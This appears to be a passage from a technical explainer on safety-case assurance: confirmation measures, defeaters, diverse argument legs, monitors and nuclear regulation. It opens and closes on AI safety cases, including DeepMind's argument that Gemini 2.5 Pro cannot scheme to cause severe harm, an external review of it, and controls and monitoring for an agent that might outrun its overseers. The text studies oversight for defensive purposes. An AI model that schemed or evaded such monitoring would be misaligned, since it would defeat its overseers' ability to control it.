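DeepMind's case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covers only deployment inside Google and assumes Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues think it is an argument about control, although DeepMind presents it as one about inability. The case also concerns only "severe harm". DeepMind gave no figure for this, and the external review assumed it meant losses of more than $1 billion. By that definition, the claim would hold even if the agent caused a loss of $900 million, 90 times RobotCorp's limit. Several defeaters also remained unresolved.

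The team, four people who played the safety experts and decision-maker over 12 weeks, responded by changing the system. They restricted the agent to product development, added monitoring of the code it writes, changed the robots to withstand harmful code, and added ways to shut down affected systems. The claim is valid for three months and only for one exact configuration. If Gemini 2.6 replaces Gemini 2.5, the agent can't add code to the product until RobotCorp has validated it again.

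This gave the team a workable argument, but not the evidence to complete it. One unresolved defeater was that an agent may act faster than any overseer can respond, even if it is bad at stealth. The team therefore also changed the decision, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. RobotCorp is fictional, so the exercise can't show that the controls would work, but it does show how much a customer has to build when the supplier's argument doesn't extend to the customer's own system.

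Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply three things with a model. The first is a list of the conditions under which the safety claim holds and what the customer must do, as suppliers of railway and automotive components already provide. The second is a description of how the model fails and how often, so that customers don't have to discover this themselves. The third is a set of capability results for an identified version of the model. An argument that a model is safe in any setting, because it lacks dangerous abilities or has no harmful aims, would be even more useful. Barrett and colleagues doubt that it will remain possible to argue that the most capable models lack dangerous abilities, and they know of no example of an argument that a model has no harmful aims.

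DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't fill this gap, because it calls for a safety case to inform the assessment only when a model reaches a critical level of capability. DeepMind considers the risk from a model below all of these levels acceptable without one. A list of conditions would help even with such a model. If the list required that outsiders be unable to write text the model might treat as instructions, the hospital would see that referral letters break this condition, and that it needs to add a safeguard and test how often that safeguard fails.

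## Measuring how much one item of evidence contributes

The hospital can't test everything at once, so it needs to know how much each test would add to its safety case. It could run the model on more letters, pay a security firm to hide instructions in some letters, or watch how carefully doctors check the summaries. An engineer can judge what an item of evidence contributes by removing it from the case and seeing which claims lose their support, or can try to put a number on its contribution.

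### Deleting the item

In a removal test, the engineer deletes one item of evidence from a finished safety case and lists the claims that no longer have enough support. The table shows the results for the invented safety case about highway driving.

| Item deleted | Claims that lose support |
|---|---|
| Proof about the planner | Lane changes |
| Tests of position error | Lane changes |
| Recordings from ordinary cars | Missed signs |
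| 5,000 simulated runs in fog | None, because the fog claim had too little support already |
| Release team's analysis of software changes | Injuries, and any other claim whose evidence came from an earlier version |
| Review by six specialists | Completeness of the hazard list, and with it the claim that the whole function is safe |

The tests of position error look like a minor detail, but deleting them costs as much as deleting the proof, which depends on them.

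The fog row shows how the removal test can understate an item's contribution. The fog claim lacks evidence on how fast drivers take over, so it fails with or without the simulation. Once a trial with drivers supplies that evidence, the claim will depend on the simulation's 5,000 runs. An engineer should therefore also ask which claims an item would support if the other gaps were closed. The test can also undervalue two items that would each be enough alone, because removing either one changes nothing.

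An item that is just strong enough to support a claim gets the same entry in the list of claims as one that supports it overwhelmingly.

### Comparing a true claim with a false one

A confirmation measure is a number for how well an item discriminates between a true claim and a false one. A simple one is the likelihood ratio:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

P(E | C) is the probability of getting the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of getting it if C is false. If the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C) is 1, the evidence contributes nothing. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the logarithm of this ratio, a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good. The logarithm is 0 for evidence that contributes nothing and negative for evidence against the claim.

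Suppose a team tests its sign recogniser on a hundred large, clean signs in daylight. A recogniser that meets its requirement passes 99% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 97% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.99/0.97, or 1.02, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.009. An engineer who was 50% confident in the recogniser before the test should be 50.5% confident after a pass. If the pass rates were 95% and 5% instead, the ratio would be 19 and the engineer's confidence should rise to 95%.

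The team can still use the easy test to reject bad versions early, because a bad recogniser is three times as likely to fail it as a good one. But a pass adds almost nothing to the safety case.

P(E | not C) is usually the harder number to estimate, because a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the claim is that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and the evidence is 30,000 tests without a failure. If a good system fails once in 100,000 demands and a bad one once in 5,000, the ratio is about 300. If the bad system fails once in 8,000 demands, the ratio is only about 32. The same test results give both ratios, so the engineer has to state what kind of bad system the test was meant to catch.

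Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which software passes a test campaign. The result depends on whether the software is correct, on the specification, and on the "oracle", which decides whether each test output is right. They admit that their input probabilities are "plucked from the air". In their results, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33.1%, a ratio of 3. The 33.1% can't be right, because under their inputs incorrect software never passes more than 30% of the time. Recalculating from those inputs gives 13.7% and a ratio of about 7.

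After a pass, they are 99.5% confident that the software is correct (99.8% with the recalculated figure), but their inputs imply 98.5% confidence before anyone has run a test. A safety case that reports only the final confidence would not show how little the tests contributed. They therefore use a confirmation measure to check that the evidence discriminates before they estimate confidence in the claim.

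The example also includes a check that the specification is easy to test, which strengthens the claim indirectly, mostly by making the tests better at catching incorrect software. If the team does this check first, the oracle is more likely to be right. By the same recalculation, incorrect software then passes only 7.6% of the time, and the ratio rises to 13.

The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* calls for evidence to cross a threshold of credibility, for example a minimum score on a confirmation measure, which gives an assessor something definite to check.

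### Counting the doubts that an item removes

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, base confidence in a claim on eliminating doubts about it. The engineer lists the claim's defeaters (reasons to doubt it) and then shows why each can be dismissed. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, an item of evidence's contribution is the set of defeaters it removes.

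Suppose a team has five doubts about the test of its sign recogniser:

- Some of the labels may be wrong.
- Some of the test photographs may also have been in the training data.
- The tested version may differ from the released one.
- The photographs may include too few wet signs at night.
- The car's camera may differ from the one that took the photographs.

The team relabels a sample, compares the two sets of files and checks the version records, which removes the first three of the five defeaters. The method's notation for this is 3/5. Herd and Burton (2024) point out in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that this does not mean that confidence in the claim is 60%.

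It would mean that only if the five doubts were equally serious and the list were complete. If the car has a much worse camera, that doubt alone may be enough to defeat the claim. The score also depends on how the team divides up its doubts. If it splits the doubt about labels into three, for missing, misplaced and swapped labels, the score rises to 5/7, or 71%, though nobody has learned anything. If the team looks harder and finds a sixth doubt, the score falls to 3/6, even though the safety case now describes the doubts more accurately.

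Counting doubts is more informative when they are of the same kind. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten minor static analyser warnings needing human review might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

When the doubts differ in kind, the list is more useful than the score because it shows what to work on next. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each is to prove justified, how much it would damage the argument's logic and confidence in its top claim, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

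### Discounting a test result

Herd and Burton calculate how much each doubt should reduce trust in a test result, instead of counting doubts. They sort the sources of uncertainty into three layers: the model, the data used to train and test it, and the "input space and task", which covers how well anyone has described the conditions and the job. A result about the model can be no better than the data, which in turn can be no better than the description of what they should cover.

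Their calculation uses subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps ignorance separate from evidence against a claim. An "opinion" consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures, they are:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is the same as in CUBICS, so with no data at all the opinion is (0, 0, 1).

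The example is a neural network that recognises traffic signs for a self-driving car on highways. When the network sees a construction sign, the car has to return control to the driver. In a public set of German traffic signs, the network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The opinion is therefore (470/482, 10/482, 2/482), or (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). Herd and Burton turn this opinion into a range of plausible values for the true recall and take the lower end, 95.6%, as a cautious estimate. This first reduction, from 98% to 95.6%, comes only from the sample size.

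The next doubt is about calibration, which is how well the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Herd and Burton measure it by the squared difference between the network's confidence and the correct answer, which adds up to 2.148 over the 480 signs. Their opinion that the network is well calibrated is (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002). If (B, D, U) is an opinion about whether to trust a result, the discounted opinion about the result is:

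b′ = B × b

d′ = B × d

u′ = D + U + B × u

Doubt about calibration therefore adds to the uncertainty about the recall, not to the count of failures. The new belief is 0.995 × 0.975, or about 0.971, and the uncertainty roughly doubles, from 0.004 to 0.009, as if the test had used about 227 signs instead of 480. The cautious estimate falls to 94%.

The last doubt is about coverage, the share of the relevant combinations of weather, light and road conditions that the data include. Herd and Burton tried a range of values for coverage instead of measuring it. The table shows the results, with the opinions recalculated from the formula.

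| What the estimate allows for | Opinion (b, d, u) | Published cautious estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.975, 0.021, 0.004 | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Also calibration | 0.971, 0.021, 0.009 | 94% | 95.1% |
| Also coverage of 99% | 0.961, 0.020, 0.019 | 91% | 93% |
| Also coverage of 90% | 0.874, 0.019, 0.108 | 70% | 78% |

The last column differs because the paper describes its ranges as 95% intervals, but the published values match 99% intervals. The paper also misstates the uncertainty of the opinion about calibration, which by its own formula should be 2/482, or 0.004. The published 0.0002 is what the formula gives for the whole test set of 12,629 pictures, most of which show other signs. Correcting both errors gives 94.3% for the second row, so the published 94% is about right, partly by luck.

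It is less clear that the discounts themselves make sense. Herd and Burton argue that bad calibration can cause misclassifications and so distort the recall. But the test counts misclassified construction signs as misses, so the ten misses already include any such errors.

The discount for coverage can be too harsh. Suppose the data cover 90% of conditions, the other 10% make up a tenth of real driving, and the network misses every sign in them. The cautious 96.2% recall would then fall to about 87%, well above the 78% in the table. The discount could also be too mild if the missing conditions are common on real roads. Herd and Burton acknowledge that more work is needed to show how well their ranges capture the actual statistical uncertainty. Until someone does that work, neither 94% nor 70% should appear in a safety case as a bound on the recall.

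### Removal with numbers

In a second paper, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, carry such opinions up to the top claim of a small safety case. This makes it possible to repeat the removal test with numbers. The network now finds 500 of 510 construction signs, and the argument has three inputs:

- If the camera and the weather are as assumed, the network meets its requirement with a probability of 97.9%, based on the test.
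- The camera and the weather are as assumed with a probability of 91.1%, based on judgement.
- If they are not as assumed, the system still copes with a probability of 50%, because there is no evidence either way.

The ordinary rules of probability then give the top claim a probability of

0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936

Deleting an item of evidence resets its input to 50%. Without the test result, the probability of the top claim falls to 50%. Without the judgement about camera and weather, it falls to 74%. Adding evidence that the system copes 95% of the time when the assumptions fail would raise the probability to about 98%. On these numbers, the test contributes most, and work on the third input would add a little.

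The paper gives 98% without any such new evidence. That figure follows only if the remaining uncertainty has a 98% chance of turning out well, which is a generous assumption about untested conditions.

A more basic problem is that the first claim is false as worded. It requires the network to classify "each construction sign image" correctly, and the network missed ten. The calculation still gives the claim a belief of 0.977 because it uses the success rate as the probability that the claim is true.

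### Implausible results from published methods

Problems like this are common in methods that calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such methods. They made slight changes to the inventors' published examples and looked for results that no sensible engineer would accept. They found such results for nine of the methods. They could not test the other three, which had no suitable example.

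One method averages the support for separate hazards. In the modified example, a system has 21 hazards with good evidence for each, and the support for the top claim is 0.80. If the proof about one hazard turns out to be worthless because someone entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, the support falls only to 0.77, and the method still accepts the argument. It also accepts the argument if the proof is sound but operating records show that another hazard occurs far more often than allowed.

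The same average depends on how the engineers divide up the hazards. If they merge 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the average falls from 0.77 to about 0.56.

Another method multiplies confidence levels instead, which causes the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway rated the evidence as certain for four of 20 hazards, very high confidence for 13 and high confidence for three. The result was "very low confidence" that the system was safe. Multiplying gives a low result for any long list of claims, since 20 claims at 95% each give only 36%.

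With a third method, reducing confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A fourth method scores a hazard log with a questionnaire. One item is whether there is "information on the competency of the personnel", so a log would score well on that item even if the information showed that the personnel were incompetent.

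Such examples show that a method can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. The methods' inventors had little evidence on that either. One group compared its method's answers with those of 31 students. They differed by about as much as a student's own answers did when the student assessed the same argument twice. This is encouraging, but the inventors had tuned the method using the same students' answers. Another group surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to release a critical system until there is much stronger evidence that they work.

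### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures occur because people apply the calculations to unsound arguments. In their approach, engineers must first show that every claim follows from the claims below it and that the only defeaters left are residual doubts. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes. The worthless proof would fail at the first stage, as would the claim that the network classifies every sign correctly.

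The reply also changes the method for combining confidence in the parts. An earlier version either multiplied the confidence in all the parts or added up the doubts. When Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied those rules to a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven parts to reach 95% overall. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They now choose a formula for each step according to how the smaller claims are related. If the claims cover separate hazards, for example, they weight each by its share of the risk.

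They multiply the result by confidence in the step's warrant, such as the claim that the hazard list is complete. With 90% confidence that the system handles the listed hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. If confidence in the list fell to almost nothing, so would confidence in safety, which removes the third method's fault.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about dividing up hazards is weaker. Suppose confidence is 95% for one hazard and 50% for another, an average of 72.5%. If the engineers split the first hazard into ten and remain 95% confident about each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since engineers would have less confidence in each smaller piece. That is true of a test campaign cut into ten, but one proof may cover all ten hazards equally well. Weighting by risk is a better answer, because the result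 stays at 72.5% if the ten pieces share the original hazard's weight. But somebody has to estimate the weights, and there is seldom good data for that.

The first stage also depends on judgement. It catches a claim with no support, but two assessors may disagree about whether a claim with 70% support counts as true. If such a claim passes, a weighted average can hide its weakness almost as easily as it could without the first stage. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that the numbers will draw attention to weak claims, but this requires someone to look at each number and not only at the total.

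A method can avoid the known counterexamples and still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked on the first by having language models play the experts who estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But repeatable results aren't necessarily accurate, since, as Graydon and Holloway observe, a method that always answered "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

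Slides on Assurance 2.0 from NCC Group (2024) propose using the numbers to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". The traffic-sign example can be used this way despite its errors. At 90% coverage, the recalculated estimate is 78%. Testing ten times as many signs would raise it by less than one percentage point, while raising coverage to 99% would bring it to 93%. Increasing coverage also helps more in the simpler worst-case calculation, which assumes that the network misses every sign in untested conditions. There, testing more signs would raise the estimate from 87% to 88%, while increasing coverage would raise it to 95%. The team should therefore collect pictures in the missing conditions first, even though neither calculation establishes the true recall.

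## What a second, different kind of evidence adds

Testing more signs of the same kind would not have helped the traffic-sign team much, but a different method might help more, depending on which claim it supports.

A safety case can use different methods for different claims, as the one for highway driving does. Strong evidence for one claim then doesn't fill a gap in the evidence for another, so even a flawless proof about the planner leaves the fog claim unsupported. A safety case can also use several methods to support the same claim, each providing a separate line of argument that engineers call a leg. One leg can make up for a weakness in another, provided that they don't fail for the same reason.

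### Two legs for one claim

Suppose an engineer thinks a program is as likely to meet its safety requirement as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The program passes a test campaign with a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning a program that meets the requirement is five times as likely to pass as one that doesn't. The odds are now 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Static analysis, which has a ratio of 10 when used alone, then finds nothing wrong. If the two methods are independent, the ratios multiply, and the odds become 50 to 1, a probability of 98%.

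Independence here means that a bad program that passes the tests is no more likely than other bad programs to pass the analysis. The two methods are not independent if both rely on the same flawed specification. Suppose there are 100 good programs, which pass both methods, and 100 bad ones. Ten of the bad programs correctly implement a wrong specification, so they also pass both. The other 90 contain coding errors. The tests catch 80 of these programs, and the analysis catches all 90.

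| Evidence | Good programs that pass | Bad programs that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Tests alone | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Tests and analysis, if independent | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| Tests and analysis, with the shared specification | 100 | 10 | 91% |

After the tests, the analysis only halves the number of bad programs, so its ratio is 2 instead of 10. If the analysis had come first, the tests would have added nothing. No further tool that works from the same specification can raise confidence above 91%. A person who compares the specification with what users need would raise it to 98% if they spotted the mistake in eight of the ten cases.

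In their safety case about cyberattacks, Barrett, Fox and colleagues faced the problem that each of seven parts needed 99.3% confidence. They suggest that supporting one claim with several diverse sub-arguments, or legs, might help. If two legs each leave 8% doubt and the doubts can be multiplied, 0.64% doubt remains, so confidence is 99.36%, which is enough. But if there is a 2% chance that one mistake has undermined both legs, confidence cannot exceed 98%.

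### How legs come to fail together

The legs of a safety case can fail together for reasons other than a shared specification. If a test set and a set of robustness proofs both start from the same labelled pictures, neither covers a kind of coat missing from those pictures. If engineers use one simulator to train a detector, choose its monitor's threshold and test both, unrealistic fog in the simulator affects all three results. A team that misreads a requirement will probably misread it again when it writes the tests.

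Debugging can make the legs of a safety argument more alike. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine this effect in systems that run several versions of a program. Testing makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. For example, if engineers debug two versions with the same tests, the faults left in both are the ones those tests can't find.

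Even separate teams with separate equipment can overlook the same errors. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) cites a study of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. The study found that physicists around the world checked one another's work for more than a century and were still overconfident about its accuracy.

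### Tests and proof with doubtful assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood describe four kinds of two-legged argument in use. The first pairs a proof with statistical testing, and the second pairs evidence about the development process with an evaluation of the finished product. In the third, a simple argument covers the weak points of an elaborate main argument. In the fourth, two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other.

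The value of combining two lines of evidence, or "legs", depends partly on how likely the assumptions behind each are to be false. Suppose a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the tests represent real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the engineers are only 99% sure that the tests are representative, their doubt about the failure rate roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can never bring that doubt below 1%.

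In their main example, each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. The testing leg leaves a further 10% doubt even if its assumptions are true, so it gives 81% confidence alone. The proof leg gives 90%, because the claim is certain if the specification is right. For the two together,

doubt = 0.1 × P(only the proof's assumptions are false) + P(both legs' assumptions are false)

The table also shows the result for two testing legs. The 94.5% and 90% in the last column are calculated from this formula, and the other figures are Bloomfield and Littlewood's.

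| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Two testing legs | A testing leg and a proof leg |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as if independent | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10%, always false together | 81% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the two legs together are no stronger than the better one alone. Two testing legs can't exceed 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously give two sound test campaigns no more credit than one.

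They consider the top row unrealistic for most projects. Engineers who discover that their tests did not match real use may "not understand things well" in general, and should also doubt their specification. The evidence from the two legs can also be linked. A single test failure refutes a proof that the software has no faults, which leaves only the testing leg. That leg can still support the claim, because one failure and 6,635 demands without failure still give 99% confidence if the tests represent real use.

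Engineers may be able to choose argument legs whose weaknesses rarely coincide. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this might be easier for arguments than for systems, because people may better understand how an argument can go wrong. However, they expect that such legs would have to assume less and so would need more evidence.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, showed that a favourable result can reduce confidence in a safety claim. They modelled an argument with a testing leg and a verification leg, in which someone proves that the system meets its specification. The claim is that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The tests depend on an oracle, which judges whether each output is right, and the proof depends on the specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously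 assumed that a wrong oracle passes every test and that every system satisfies a wrong specification.

Adding a second leg usually reduces doubt. In one of their cases, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. This case is favourable because the specification and the oracle are both wrong only 10% of the time, compared with 17.5% if their errors were independent. With independent errors, the formula gives a combined doubt of about 7%. In another case, the errors coincide more often than they would by chance, and adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

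They then searched for inputs that would make the extra leg harmful, and found these:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The reason is easier to see in counts, calculated from the model's inputs, for a million projects that match the engineer's beliefs. About 782,000 of the systems pass the tests, and about 290 of these are unsafe, nearly all because both the specification and the oracle are wrong. Only about 1 system in 100 is perfect, and when the specification is right, an imperfect system almost never passes the verification that follows. The verification therefore rejects more than 770,000 systems that were safe enough, but passes nearly all the unsafe ones because their specifications are wrong. About 8,800 systems remain, of which about 290 are unsafe, so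 the share of unsafe systems rises from 0.04% to 3.3%.

An engineer with these beliefs should therefore be suspicious when the proof succeeds, since a wrong specification has become a much more likely explanation. The beliefs are strange, because the engineer is 99.97% sure of the specification but expects hardly any system to be perfect. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that real experts may not think this way, and they don't claim to know whether the effect occurs in practice. They also found no case in which adding helpful tests to a helpful proof lowered confidence. Still, the example gives a reason to re-examine the specification whenever a very strict check succeeds unexpectedly.

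### One tested channel and one simple channel

The same questions arise when a system's safety depends on two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

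Multiplying two channels' failure rates understates how often both fail when the same demands are hard for both. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million. Even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail once in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times the product.

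Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply legitimately. For the simple channel, they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could ever make it fail dangerously, instead of its failure rate. The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p × q

where p is the probability that the tested channel fails on a demand and q is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

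The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the tested one does. The chance of system failure is then the chance that the tested channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is the same for every demand, so it gives no information about whether the next demand will be a hard one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

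If the tested channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple channel has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This figure averages over the assessor's uncertainty about the simple channel. There is a 99% chance that design faults will never defeat the protection, and a 1% chance that the protection is no better than the tested channel alone.

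The multiplication also treats p and q as known, whereas assessors have to estimate them. If the tested channel fails in a trial, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubt into an extra term, C, and assume that the system then fails on every demand:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, which makes the total in the example 2 in 100,000. If better evidence reduced both p and q to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Any further improvement would have to come from reducing the shared doubt.

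Similar arithmetic applies to a single system. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, calculates the probability that a system fails by multiplying the chance that it is faulty by the chance that it fails if it is faulty. If analysis and review justify 90% confidence that the system has no faults, tests need only show that a faulty version would fail less than once in 100 demands to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, about 300 tests without a failure would be enough, instead of 3,000. Rushby notes that early nuclear practice seems not to have counted the chance that a system has no faults. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the 90% confidence is justified, and that is hard to justify from the development process alone.

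### A simple monitor for a learned component

A learned component is a poor candidate for the possibly perfect channel, partly because it is hard to verify formally (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*). A recogniser that has missed 4 signs in 20,000 is also known to be imperfect, so its q is 1 and the bound is no better than the tested channel's own failure rate. A second neural network may still catch many of the first one's mistakes, but the developer has to measure how many.

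The learned component therefore has to be the tested channel, with something much simpler to watch it. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to monitors:

system failure rate ≤ M + F × q

F is the failure rate of the component that performs the task, q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the failure rate of anything the two share.

Suppose a warehouse robot's learned controller would drive into someone once in 10,000 hours. A monitor cuts the motors when a laser scanner detects an object within the stopping distance. The monitor's logic is a few lines long, and after a proof and a review, assessors estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is imperfect. Multiplying the two figures gives one collision in 10 million hours. But the controller uses the same scanner, which misses a person in dark clothing at a critical moment once in 100,000 hours. The collision rate is therefore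 about 1 in 100,000 hours, a hundred times worse than the multiplication suggests. Giving the monitor a separate sensor would reduce collisions far more than improving the proof.

A monitor must also check for the condition that makes the system unsafe. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer used its readings only if both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

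A monitor can cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded. False alarms matter less for the warehouse robot, which can usually stop safely, than for a car in fast traffic.

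The condition "object within the stopping distance" matches "about to hit someone" better in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat this match as a matter of reliability, which the developer has to measure separately from q. For a car, a condition such as "pedestrian about to step into the road" would match the danger better, but recognising it takes another learned component.

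A simple monitor also helps when a system changes often. A developer who retrains the controller has to estimate F again, but the evidence about the monitor's logic remains valid as long as the monitor takes no input from the controller and the robot's stopping distance is unchanged.

Perfection is a strict requirement even for simple devices. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" channel instead in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*. Rushby describes the corresponding idea for a whole system, in which the system is either free of faults or has only a minuscule chance of failure.

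### The two legs in British nuclear practice

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two kinds of evidence for computer-based safety systems. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls them "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". An operator generally needs both to claim that such a system fails on fewer than about 3 in 10 demands. The guide treats 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim anyone can justify for a single system with current techniques.

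For production excellence, the operator shows that the developers followed current standards, ran a modern quality system and tested every function. For independent confidence-building, a team independent of the suppliers analyses the finished software's code, reviews the design process and assesses the tests. It also checks whether the shared specification was adequate. Statistical testing can belong to either leg. If the developers have done it, the independent team need only assess whether they did it properly.

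ONR takes several precautions against the legs failing together. It wants the independent team to use different methods from the supplier's wherever this is reasonably practicable. If a weakness in production calls for extra work, such as static analysis, that work does not count towards the independent leg. The independent team can still use static analysis if it does so differently, for example with a different tool. Where a plant needs diverse systems for its most important safety functions and one system is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

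Evidence from one leg can also count against the other. If the independent team finds many faults, they suggest that the production process let through others like them. The operator must then re-examine that process as well as correct the faults, and repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. Strengthening one leg may reduce what ONR requires of the other, but both must be sound.

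One kind of evidence was weak in the safety case for the UK HPR1000, a reactor design proposed for Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reported significant shortfalls in production excellence for the computer platform, FirmSys, and accepted a programme of work to address them. It also found that a separate, hardware-based platform for the secondary protection system provided adequate diversity.

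Strigini (2025) explains why regulators like extra evidence that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain to be true. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that the chance of an accident per mission is 1 in 10 million. If nothing is known about the other 1%, the risk of an accident on the first mission could be as high as 1%. Suppose a backup argument shows that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong. The worst-case risk then falls to about 1 in a million. The backup argument matters most at the start and eventually stops helping as experience of safe operation accumulates.

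ONR's procedure doesn't specify how much strength in one leg can make up for weakness in the other, and leaves much of this to inspectors' judgement. Adelard, a consultancy, reports in *Nuclear regulations in transition* that it is leading research on this balance for a forum of British nuclear operators and regulators. The question is most pressing for bought-in components, because static analysis requires the supplier's code, and ONR notes that operators will need suppliers' cooperation to get it.

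## How assessors check that each method's limits are respected

An assessor who weighs two legs of a safety case by judgement must still check that neither gets credit for more than it established. Few AI assessors publish how they do this, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a full procedure. Six people reviewed the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, so the total was roughly four person-months. Together they knew safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case.

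The review team had little contact with the developer, DeepMind. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. For everything else, the team relied on published documents. Robin Bloomfield, who helped write the review, also co-developed Assurance 2.0, the framework the team applied, so the exercise was partly a demonstration of his own method.

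The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends this attitude, which helps counter bias, since people who write a safety case tend to notice whatever supports it. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's opinion influenced the others. Together, these lists contained many of the concerns that the team later developed. At the end, the team reread the lists and found a few significant doubts it had not followed up. One was that DeepMind treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partly capable of it.

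### The decision, the claim and the system

An assessor begins with the decision the safety case is meant to support, because that determines how strong the evidence has to be. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used this case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. They listed 14 purposes it might have had, from justifying a deployment to preventing regulation, and held it to the standard for a deployment decision. Some of their criticism is therefore about documents that a research paper wouldn't include, such as a hazard log.

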